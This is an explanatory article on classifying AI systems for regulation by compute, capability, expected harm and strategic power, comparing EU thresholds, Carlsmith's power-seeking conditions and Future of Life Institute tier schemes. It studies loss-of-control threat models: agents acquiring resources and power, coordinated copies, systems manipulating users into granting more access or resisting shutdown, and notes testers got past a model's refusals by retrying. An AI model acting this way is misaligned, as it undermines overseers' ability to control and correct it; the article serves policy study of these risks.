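# Classifying AI systems by capability or power for regulation

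## What does it mean to regulate AI systems by tier?

Tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI systems into classes, or tiers, and attaches a fixed set of duties to each. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra obligations on companies whose models took a very large amount of computation to train, and several leading developers have voluntarily promised to tighten their safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous skills. Some writers on AI policy want to go further and grade systems by how much power they have relative to humans, which no existing law does. Whether a law should do this depends partly on whether anyone can measure that power and whether people's ability to control an AI system changes as the system gets stronger.

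### The parts of a tier rule

Regulating by tier requires a measurable property, a threshold on that property, and duties that apply once a system crosses the threshold. American export controls on computers in the 1990s worked this way. They restricted exports of "high-performance computers", defined at first as machines with a theoretical speed above 195 million operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary by the legal research institute LawAI, presents the case as a warning because computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

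The AI Act's rule for the largest models has the same structure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Erben, Negele and colleagues describe these duties in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre.

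A threshold can also be a finding, such as that a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use thresholds of this kind. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), those frameworks and the compute-based laws share a gap because they bind the developer but barely address who else may obtain the capability.

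A regulator can define the duties for each tier by prescribing particular safeguards, or by setting a ceiling on risk and letting the company find the cheapest way to stay under it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop, suggests that prescribing safeguards may be better while the science of safeguards is young and regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

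### Five things a tier can be built on

Most of the disagreement is about which property should determine a system's tier. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists revenue, number of users and number of parameters among the candidates, but the debate over advanced AI is mostly about five others: a system's use, training compute, capability, expected harm and strategic power. These can place the same model in quite different tiers. One example is DeepSeek V4-Pro, a general-purpose language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. It is an "open-weight" model, which means that anyone can download, run and modify it.

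A use-based scheme assigns tiers according to what an AI system is used for. The AI Act has four classes of this sort alongside its compute rule. According to a 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis, the Act bans some uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour, imposes strict requirements on uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure, requires transparency for another class, and leaves the rest largely alone. V4-Pro's class therefore depends on its use. It is part of a high-risk system if an employer uses it to rank job applicants, but it probably falls in the lowest class if someone uses it to tidy their private notes. The Act calls these classes levels of risk, although Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, object that the classes are not defined by the likelihood and severity of harm.

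Training compute gives a single figure, and for V4-Pro that figure is awkwardly close to the EU line. The developer's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text and 49 billion active parameters, the portion of the model's adjustable numbers that does the work on any one token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

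6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That estimate is 3% below 10²⁵, but it covers only the first and largest stage of training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and combined their skills in one model. If the countable operations from that later stage exceed about 3 × 10²³, V4-Pro is over the threshold. Which operations count is open to interpretation. Erben and colleagues recommend including, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters.

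A system's capability is what it can do when it has a task and adequate tools, regardless of what its owners allow in practice. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as good as systems only two months old. So a model's tier depends on who picks the tests and which subject they cover. V4-Pro solved 96% of a set of high-school math competition problems, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. A threshold in mathematics would very likely put the two models in the same tier, but a 50% threshold on the hacking challenges would separate them.

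Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Caputo and colleagues give an example in which regulators accept an 85% chance of a minor harm but reject a 95% chance, and accept a 1% chance of a serious harm but reject a 5% chance. If regulators based these decisions on a single threshold for expected harm, they would have to treat the serious harm as between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. Someone has to choose that number, and the choice is more political than technical.

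Estimating expected harm also means considering who might misuse the model and what defences they would meet. V4-Pro's open weights matter a good deal here. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older, on short hacking tasks. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by trying again. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 to run with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5. A developer also cannot monitor or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, which is why AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the release of dangerously capable open models as a persistent and irreversible risk. These facts don't put a number on V4-Pro's expected harm, but they are a fair reason to rank it above that of a closed model with equal skills.

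Strategic power is a system's ability to achieve its goals in the real world against opposition, given its skills, resources and access. It depends on how the system is deployed. V4-Pro has almost none on a disconnected laptop, but would have more if thousands of copies ran with money and internet access. The tests above were not designed to measure strategic power. The closest is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model that was not at the frontier in hacking. That network had no active defenders, so even this test did not measure performance against active opposition. V4-Pro probably counts as weak in strategic power, but the evidence is indirect.

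Of the five bases, those that are easier to establish tend to be worse indicators of danger. Compute is easy to measure but is the weakest indicator, while expected harm and strategic power are much closer to what a regulator worries about but much harder to determine. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that compute should serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, while capability thresholds can trigger additional safeguards. Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical estimates of harm wherever the science allows, representative scenarios where it does not, and tiers based on capability alone only where scenarios fail as well.

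### Why regulators want tiers, and what tiers cost

Regulating by tier is attractive because it can reserve heavy duties for the handful of systems that warrant them and spare thousands of small ones. Compute thresholds help because training compute costs money, so the duties fall on developers who can afford them. Erben and colleagues suggest using such thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability over the years.

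Tiers also require a company to define the unacceptable level of danger and commit to a response before it sees the test results, and outsiders can see what it committed to. This matters because a company that has just spent a fortune training a model is badly placed to decide how much danger is too much. Caputo and colleagues note that, without regulation, companies set these levels themselves, but regard the choice as a matter for governments and public deliberation.

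A third advantage is predictability, which LawAI calls "ex ante clarity". A developer should be able to tell whether a rule will apply to a model before deploying it, and ideally before building it. Compute is fairly predictable because developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help to check it. Capability is less predictable because the decisive tests can't be run until the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that laws rely on compute, despite reasonable criticism, mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify early.

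But every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a model does not suddenly become dangerous between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 10.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the threshold risks missing dangerous models, while lowering it risks covering harmless ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with figures from the time. A threshold of 10²⁶, then above the frontier, would cover models whose new abilities are hard to predict. At 10²⁵ the models covered might already be dangerous, and a threshold of 10²⁴ would be cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, which place borderline systems in the stricter tier, with wider buffers where measurement is poor or the stakes are high. These buffers make it less likely that a dangerous system escapes the stricter rules, but they also subject more harmless systems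 to them.

A sharp line also encourages people to build things that fall just outside it. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and LawAI recounts how the Soviet Union then developed a weapon that could travel through space without technically entering orbit, which complied with the treaty's wording but defeated its goal. An AI developer could similarly shift computation from training, where a threshold counts it, to running the finished model, where it may not. Developers have commercial reasons to do this anyway. Newer "reasoning" models gain much of their skill by computing for longer before they answer, and Erben and colleagues consider this one of the changes that have weakened the link between training compute and capability.

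A fixed compute line also goes out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, the line covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's line within months, and that the Commission had not committed to moving it, although it dates from 2023. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given level of skill with less computation, so the same line can miss models that it should cover. DeepSeek's next release hints at this, since its base model performs on a par with V4-Pro's while using at most 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Training compute also depends on the quantity of training text, so this does not prove that the newer model took less computation to train,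 but changes of this sort make a compute line outdated. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission itself regards training compute as an imperfect proxy and has said that it may change its approach.

Regulators can fix an outdated threshold if the law provides for updates, as the AI Act does. Basing tiers on a badly chosen property is a more serious problem, because changing the threshold won't fix it.

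### Control, alignment and the names for advanced AI

Any choice of which property defines the tiers assumes something about what would keep an AI system safe. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong about AI agents that could outmanoeuvre humanity, suggests that such agents could be safe either because their goals are compatible with human interests or because people understand the limits of their capabilities and enforce those limits.

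The first route is usually called alignment, the degree to which a system's own aims match what its developers or users intend. The second is control, people's ability to limit, correct and shut down a system even if it does not cooperate. Either could be enough for safety, since people might be able to switch off a badly aligned system, and a well-aligned one might do no harm even if nobody could switch it off. The distinction matters for tiers because people's ability to control a system depends on how powerful it is relative to them. If safety rests on control, it seems natural to grade systems by power. If it rests on alignment, a regulator can use a system's power to judge how bad a failure would be but not how likely one is.

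Public debate usually marks the stages of AI with two other terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI commonly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ a lot. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. LawAI sees some value in using these terms as tiers, because they are familiar and because leading companies say they are trying to build such systems, which lets the public hold them to account for that goal. The terms are much weaker as legal categories, because people use "AGI" inconsistently, no agreed test shows when a system has reached it, and a system can be dangerous in one field long before it is general. The LessWrong post similarly objects that both terms leave open which capabilities would cause humanity to lose control of events.

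Grading by strategic power is meant to answer that complaint, and it produces three tiers. A low-power system has less strategic power than capable humans. An intermediate system is comparable to capable people or organisations but remains well below humanity as a whole. A high-power system, also called strategically superhuman, has more strategic power than the best-organised human groups. One reader of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that this standard shifts, since people with strong AI tools of their own are harder to beat.

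The policy argument for these tiers depends on three claims. The first is that people can control low-power systems, even poorly aligned ones. The second is that people cannot control high-power systems, so safety would have to come from aligning them or not building them. The third is that policy makes the most difference to the systems in between, where control might succeed or fail depending on what governments and developers do.

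## How can an AI system's strategic power be compared with that of humans?

Calling an AI system weaker or stronger than people requires deciding which people to compare it with, and on which abilities. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, posted on LessWrong in 2025 under the name benwr, proposes comparing AI agents with the best human groups by how well each acts strategically in the real world. This sets a high bar for a "strategically superhuman" agent, since an agent that could outwit any single politician might still lose to a government.

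### The best human groups as a yardstick

Strategic action requires several skills, which benwr associates with world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The post lists at least three that matter today. An agent must be able to model and predict the world across some broad domain, especially the behaviour of individuals and groups. It needs social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building. It must also be able to plan and acquire resources over years, adjusting its plans as circumstances change. The projects that worry benwr most are attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs most obviously demand these skills.

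The list leaves out much of what people can do. An AI system that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone who can, so lacking that skill hardly limits its power. For the same reason, benwr thinks that AGI is the wrong milestone. A system could be a formidable strategist and still fail a test of AGI because it lacks some irrelevant skill. Such skills may be harder for AI to acquire than the strategic ones, so a regulator who waited for AGI might act too late.

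Great technical skill might also arrive without strategic skill. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* considers an AI system that becomes extremely fast at AI research but has to learn almost everything about people without interacting with any during training. Such a system might not reach superhuman strategy with realistic resources, although benwr doesn't find this plausible. The post's main claim is that existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) won't begin before agents reach human level at strategy, but will probably begin soon after.

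benwr concedes that "strategically superhuman" is just as vague as "AGI", but thinks it gets closer to the central problem. The vagueness would still trouble a lawmaker. If one agent persuaded people better than any political campaign but couldn't keep to a plan for more than a month, and another planned superbly but persuaded nobody, the definition couldn't rank them, because it doesn't assign weights to the three skills. Looking at the best human groups doesn't help much either, since a general staff, a trading firm and a political party each excel at something different.

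### Would the system seek power at all?

Two earlier definitions put more weight on whether a system has the kind of mind that would pursue power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy, sets three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
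- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves, so Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner. But it models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner in his sense, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions.

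Carlsmith sets a lower bar for skill than benwr does. A system has to beat the best humans at only some of the tasks that bring power, so one that excelled at hacking and little else might qualify. He chose a low bar deliberately because he wanted to include every seriously dangerous system, even if that meant including some that pose little threat. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also doesn't require a planner to have any particular opportunities to act, so even a system that can only answer questions can qualify. His conditions therefore cover systems that could make a serious bid for power if they got the chance.

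Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, group agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness together as "Property X", which they treat as separate from capability. They compare capability to the amount of electricity the world can generate, and Property X to the carbon emitted in generating it. The climate is in danger only when the world generates a lot of electricity and much of it is dirty. On this view, AI could become very capable without becoming dangerous in this way if it stayed low in Property X, and they believe such systems could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI.

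They rated seven well-known systems, including these four:

| System | What it was | Property X | Reasons for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Software that identifies people from images | None/low | No agency or strategic planning; perhaps limited strategic awareness from modelling emotions |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's chatbot, as of 2023 | Low/medium | No agency or strategic planning; potential strategic awareness from modelling users |
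| CICERO | Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy | Medium | Agency and strategic planning in one restricted domain |
| GATO | DeepMind's single model for many tasks, from video games to moving a robot arm | High | Planning and strategic awareness within each of many domains |

The ratings are the personal judgements of Matteucci and colleagues, who acknowledge that nobody could yet measure Property X directly. They predicted that other experts would give similar ratings. The rated systems are also old. The row for ChatGPT describes a chatbot from 2023, so it is a poor guide to the models that OpenAI has since offered under the same name.

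GATO's place at the top shows why Property X can't serve as a measure of power. GATO could play video games and stack blocks, but it's hard to see how it could have outmanoeuvred anyone, whereas CICERO at least negotiated alliances with human players. Matteucci and colleagues, who weren't trying to rate power, divide risk into hazard (the system's dangerous attributes), exposure (where it is deployed and how far the harm could reach) and vulnerability (how well prepared people are). Property X belongs to hazard, but strategic power also depends on exposure and vulnerability.

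### One model in four settings

An example helps to separate what the model contributes to a system's power from what its surroundings contribute. Suppose a company trains a model that can predict, persuade and plan as well as an excellent chief executive, then runs it in four settings without changing its parameters.

A model running in a sealed simulation that can't affect the outside world has zero strategic power, even if it conquers everything inside the simulation, as benwr says of a nearly identical case. Its capability is unchanged. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Being confined to the simulation doesn't change how well the model would handle a real negotiation if someone gave it one.

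The company then moves the model to a laptop with an internet connection and gives it a small sum of money. The model can now send emails, take on paid work and try to persuade people, which gives it about as much power as a talented person with no connections.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* says that humanity loses on the day someone creates a strategic agent that neither has compatible goals nor operates under enforced limits. A reader objected that a small agent on a laptop might fail both conditions, spend its little money badly and harm nobody. In reply, benwr said that strategic action depends on context, so the laptop agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. People don't need to understand or limit agents that are obviously much weaker than they are.

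In the next setting, the model runs a business with $10 billion and several hundred staff. Nobody has retrained the model, so its own skills are unchanged, but the staff can do things it can't, such as walking round a factory. The same reader still doubted that the best strategists achieve much without resources, but agreed that a system that was better at strategy than humans and had about $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

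*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has useful terms for what did change. It separates a system's intrinsic properties, its capabilities and propensities, from three extrinsic ones. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment in which it operates. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. The business's bank account is an affordance. If the company required a human to approve every payment above $10,000, it would be restricting the model's permissions, and the model would lose much of its power even though the account still held $10 billion.

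Finally, the company runs 1,000 copies of the model at once. No copy is more skilled than the original, but the group is much faster. A project that needs 20,000 hours of work at the model's pace would take a single copy about 833 days, working day and night. If the work divided perfectly, 1,000 copies would need 20 hours. Work never divides perfectly, but even at a tenth of that efficiency they would finish in 200 hours, or a little over eight days. The copies could also hold 1,000 conversations at once, which matters if the project involves persuading people.

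Whether copying an AI system raises its capability depends on what counts as the system. If it is a single copy, copying increases power but leaves capability unchanged. If it is the whole group, capability rises too, because the group can meet deadlines that no single copy could. Carlsmith allows for the second reading, since he says an AI system with advanced capabilities may consist of many smaller systems that interact.

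If the company instead trained the model further in negotiation, the model's capability would rise in every setting, but its power would rise only where it had someone to negotiate with. In the sealed simulation, its power would still be zero. Nobody has a formula for strategic power, but skill and resources seem to combine more like multiplication than addition, because plenty of one adds little power when the other is close to zero.

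More skill can even reduce a system's power, because people decide how much access to give it. A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of an AI accountant that is capable enough to hack its client's accounts. The client might prefer a less capable human who certainly couldn't do that.

The example also shows a weakness in benwr's reply about the laptop. Acquiring resources is one of the three strategic skills, so a good enough strategist might not lack them for long. If a regulator graded the model only on the resources it has today, it could stay in the lowest tier until shortly before it became dangerous. Stix and colleagues' account of a "state of vulnerability" avoids this problem because it includes advanced systems that have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control. A tier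 based on power would likewise need to cover both what a system has and what it could acquire, which is much harder to establish.

### Does intelligence bring power?

So far the example has assumed that strategic skill turns into power once the resources are available. Some writers think this connection is weaker than discussions of superintelligence suggest. In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) discusses, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "intelligence" is a slippery concept and that people reason better about advanced AI by dividing it into capability and power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very advanced, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and controlling it.

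Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI systems' power are external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that redesigned itself would still have no bank account, licence or vote. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) makes a similar point about benefits. It treats capability as potential whose consequences depend on how organisations and markets use it, and notes that a system can outperform humans in selected domains without producing matching economic gains.

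*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains confuses it with power. By that definition, Donald Trump should be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, which few people would accept. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having lots of people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Developers currently make models smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which Patel thinks isn't strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal commercial ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the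 world.

One reader replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter in addition to intelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, another reader argued that human societies have to bring together people with different abilities and aims, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. Thousands of near-identical copies of one model might cooperate without that kind of direction. This reply also weakens the contrast between a single AI and an automated firm, since many copies of one model could staff the firm.

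The distinction between intelligence and power is a strong objection to any scheme that infers power from scores in mathematics or coding. It is a weaker objection to benwr's definition, which already includes persuasion, delegation and coalition building among its skills and uses success in action as its standard. But authority is still a problem for the definition, because authority isn't a skill. People follow a president's orders because they accept the office. An AI system, however clever, can't hold an office that people refuse to give it, so it would have to work through someone who holds one.

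How reassuring this is depends on whether people keep refusing to give AI systems power. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external, so their claim is partly a recommendation. But Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressures to push people towards using AI systems in more complex, higher-stakes settings, with broader affordances and permissions. If that happens, AI systems could gain a lot of power without becoming much more intelligent, because people would give it to them.

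### Humans with better tools

A standard based on human power shifts as that power changes. One reader of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* worried that AI might therefore become arbitrarily powerful without ever counting as superhuman, as long as people with AI tools kept pace. The shifting standard didn't trouble benwr, since human strategic ability has always changed. Crowdfunding, for example, let people coordinate in ways they previously couldn't.

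The reader then suggested that people might escape the predicament by trying to keep their own abilities ahead of AI's. benwr accepted this as a possibility in principle but not as a central hope, because of "strategy-stealing", in which AI systems can often use whatever makes people more effective. For example, if a general staff buys a better forecasting tool, an AI agent can probably use the same tool. The exceptions benwr mentions are changes to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces and genetically enhanced children.

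Legal authority looks like another exception, and a more practical one. A court can freeze a bank account and a government can order a data centre to shut down, but an AI agent can't copy the right to do either. It could still try to influence the people who have that right, or move its money and computation elsewhere, so the size of humans' advantage depends on how quickly institutions act.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, wrote that the chance of a rogue agent, human or AI, taking control of the world depends mostly on how its capabilities compare with those of other agents. The same AI system could then be a minor nuisance in a world full of equally capable systems under human direction, and a serious threat if it were the only one.

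Any legal rating of an AI system's power therefore needs a date and a named comparison group. Suppose an agent is slightly better at strategy than the best-organised human groups in January. If those groups obtain comparable AI tools by December, the agent drops out of the top tier even though nobody has changed it. A town council without the tools would still be outmatched. Comparing AI with the best human groups shows whether anybody could resist it, but not how exposed everyone else is. The tests would also need updating because, as Carlsmith notes, the kinds of task that bring power can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

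### What should a power-based rule apply to?

Across the four settings, the model's capability stayed constant while its power ranged from zero to that of a large company or more. Capability is therefore a property of a model, at least when the model has adequate tools, while strategic power is a property of a deployment or a whole population of deployed systems. A law that grades AI by power therefore can't simply assign each model a tier.

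Legal definitions can blur the difference between an AI system's capabilities and the power people give it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggests that policy makers could limit a law to systems with certain capabilities. One example is physical interaction, which it defines as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors. Another is the ability to make automated decisions, which excludes systems that only make suggestions to a human. But one bank could use a model to suggest which loans to approve while another let the same model approve them. The automated-decision criterion therefore describes what the bank allows the system to do, even though it sounds like a property of the system.

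A rule could still apply to models if it graded each one by the most powerful deployment that a regulator could reasonably expect. This would let the developer test the model and take precautions before anyone else uses it. But someone can nearly always give a model more money and access, or run more copies of it, so a cautious regulator would place most capable models in a high tier, including many that people use only for tasks like drafting emails. The scheme would then be close to grading by capability.

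Applying the rule to deployments fits the idea of strategic power better, and it puts the duties on whoever decides what the system may do. Stix and colleagues recommend steps that would suit such a rule. The operator would check whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military use or AI research, then remove any affordance the task doesn't need and restrict permissions to the minimum. A company that wanted to raise its system's spending limit from $10,000 to $10 million might first have to move it to a stricter tier. But an operator can change such a limit in minutes, and a regulator may never find out. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, which could take a system out of its tier without anyone intending it.

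Even a well-enforced rule of that kind could miss power spread across many deployments. Suppose that 1,000 companies each give one copy of a model control of $10 million. No single deployment looks like a threat to a government, but together the copies control $10 billion. The total matters if the copies coordinate, or if a shared flaw from training leads them all to act badly at once. Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe allows for this, since he asks whether the combined power-seeking of AI systems could disempower humanity. No single operator can see the total. For a closed model, the developer or its cloud provider can count the running copies, so a law could require one of them to report the number. Nobody has a full count of the running copies of an open-weight model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

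## Which tier schemes have been proposed for regulators?

The best-known tier schemes grade AI systems by what they can do, how independently they act or how much computation they use, rather than directly by strategic power. They mostly leave regulators to decide where to set limits. None of them is law, and two began as ways to discuss AI progress rather than as draft rules.

### Licences for three categories

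*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) presents one of the simplest schemes. It was submitted to a forum convened by the US Senate's majority leader. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He sorts AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable systems. Narrow systems do a specific task or work in a specific domain. Controllable general-purpose systems range up to the level of the brightest human minds, and perhaps beyond it in some domains. Uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence, far exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

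A narrow system would need an independent audit and a licence only if its developer intended it for a high-risk use, such as running critical infrastructure. Existing sector regulators could often handle other narrow systems. A highly capable general-purpose system would always need an audit and a licence before deployment, and its developer would have to prove that it was suitable. Nobody would get a licence even to develop an uncontrollable system, at least until people were certain they could control it.

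A licensing authority would struggle with the boundary between the last two categories. A system slightly better than the brightest humans at nearly everything would be too strong for the general-purpose category but wouldn't far exceed humans, so it would fit neither. Tegmark also makes uncontrollability part of the definition of superintelligence, although whether such a system can be controlled is a question that needs evidence. Because the ban applies to development, the authority would have to predict which category a system would fall into before anyone had built it, and the statement offers no test for that.

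### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a more detailed scheme. A regulator would check a system for high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and its tier would be the number of these it has, from zero to three. An additional top tier would depend only on computation.

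The institute defines a high degree of each property as follows:

- **Autonomy:** the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators don't.
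- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's o3 qualifies, but GPT-4 and Siri don't.

The institute counts these properties because it thinks the danger comes from combining them. Humans are the only species that has all three, so a machine with all three could replace people rather than assist them, and would be the hardest kind to predict and control.

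Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) uses the same tiers but proposes different duties for deployment than the institute does. Aguirre is affiliated with the institute but wrote the essay in his own name.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties for training, in both versions | Duties for deployment: Future of Life Institute | Duties for deployment: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None | None |
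| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to break the system | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level | Approved safety case that does the same, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability, a kill switch and alignment with human values |
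| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms | Banned on the same terms |

The two versions differ most at Tier 3. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never resisting an attempt to switch it off. Aguirre notes that people can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and both he and the institute hope that AI will extend this to much longer ones. Until that happens, the institute's Tier 3 amounts to a ban on deployment. Aguirre's version might still allow deployment, because he defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a reason to believe the figure.

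### The compute caps

The training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it exceeded the computation used to train any model that existed when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. It would apply to systems built for any purpose, even a narrow model of proteins. Developers would have to report their computation starting at 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in use. Aguirre estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap on speed would correspond to about 100,000.

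The speed cap is the only part of the scheme that deals with copying. Aguirre wants it to cover systems of connected neural networks, so 1,000 copies that worked together would share one cap. It wouldn't limit the combined speed of 1,000 copies run separately by different companies.

He also specifies which computation counts. A model's total would include preparing its training data, all later rounds of training, and the training of any larger model whose outputs it learned from, but not discarded training runs. V4-Pro's main training run alone comes close to the reporting threshold, so DeepSeek would find it hard to argue under these rules that the model stays below it.

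Aguirre accepts that the caps would need to change. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, a developer could match a capped model after three years with about a sixteenth of the computation. An international agency could lower the cap in response, but he concedes that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant. Regulators would then have to rely on risk or capability.

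Because new regulation is slow, Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would be liable for harm even without proof of fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. This would give companies a reason to leave out one of the three properties before any licensing agency existed.

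### Sorting AlphaFold, a chatbot and a coding agent

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, clearly belongs in Tier 1 because it has only one of the three properties. It is better than any human at its task, which makes it strong in intelligence. But it isn't autonomous, because it produces a structure when a scientist gives it a sequence of amino acids, and it isn't general, because it does nothing else. DeepMind could train it freely, but national authorities would have to audit it wherever people could use it.

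A chatbot's tier depends on the model behind it. One that runs on GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert, so it is in Tier 1. One that runs on o3 is in Tier 2, because the Future of Life Institute considers o3 both general and expert. The institute cites o3's 85% score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and its PhD-level skills in biology, chemistry and physics. A stricter regulator might decide that one benchmark and three sciences aren't a "broad range of tasks" and put o3 in Tier 1, where its developer wouldn't have to register the model's training.

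A typical coding agent from 2026 is built on a general language model. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent reads the code, writes a fix, runs the tests and submits the result. The agent looks strong in autonomy because it completes many steps with little supervision. If the programmer has to approve every command, the human oversight could count as significant. But Aguirre's definition also includes systems that people can "easily" make autonomous, so the agent would still count as strong in autonomy if anyone could switch off the approval setting.

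The agent is probably strong in generality, since the model behind it can also draft a letter or explain a tax rule. Its developer could object that it sells the agent only for programming. If o3 qualified as strong in intelligence in early 2025, a more capable model from 2026 should too.

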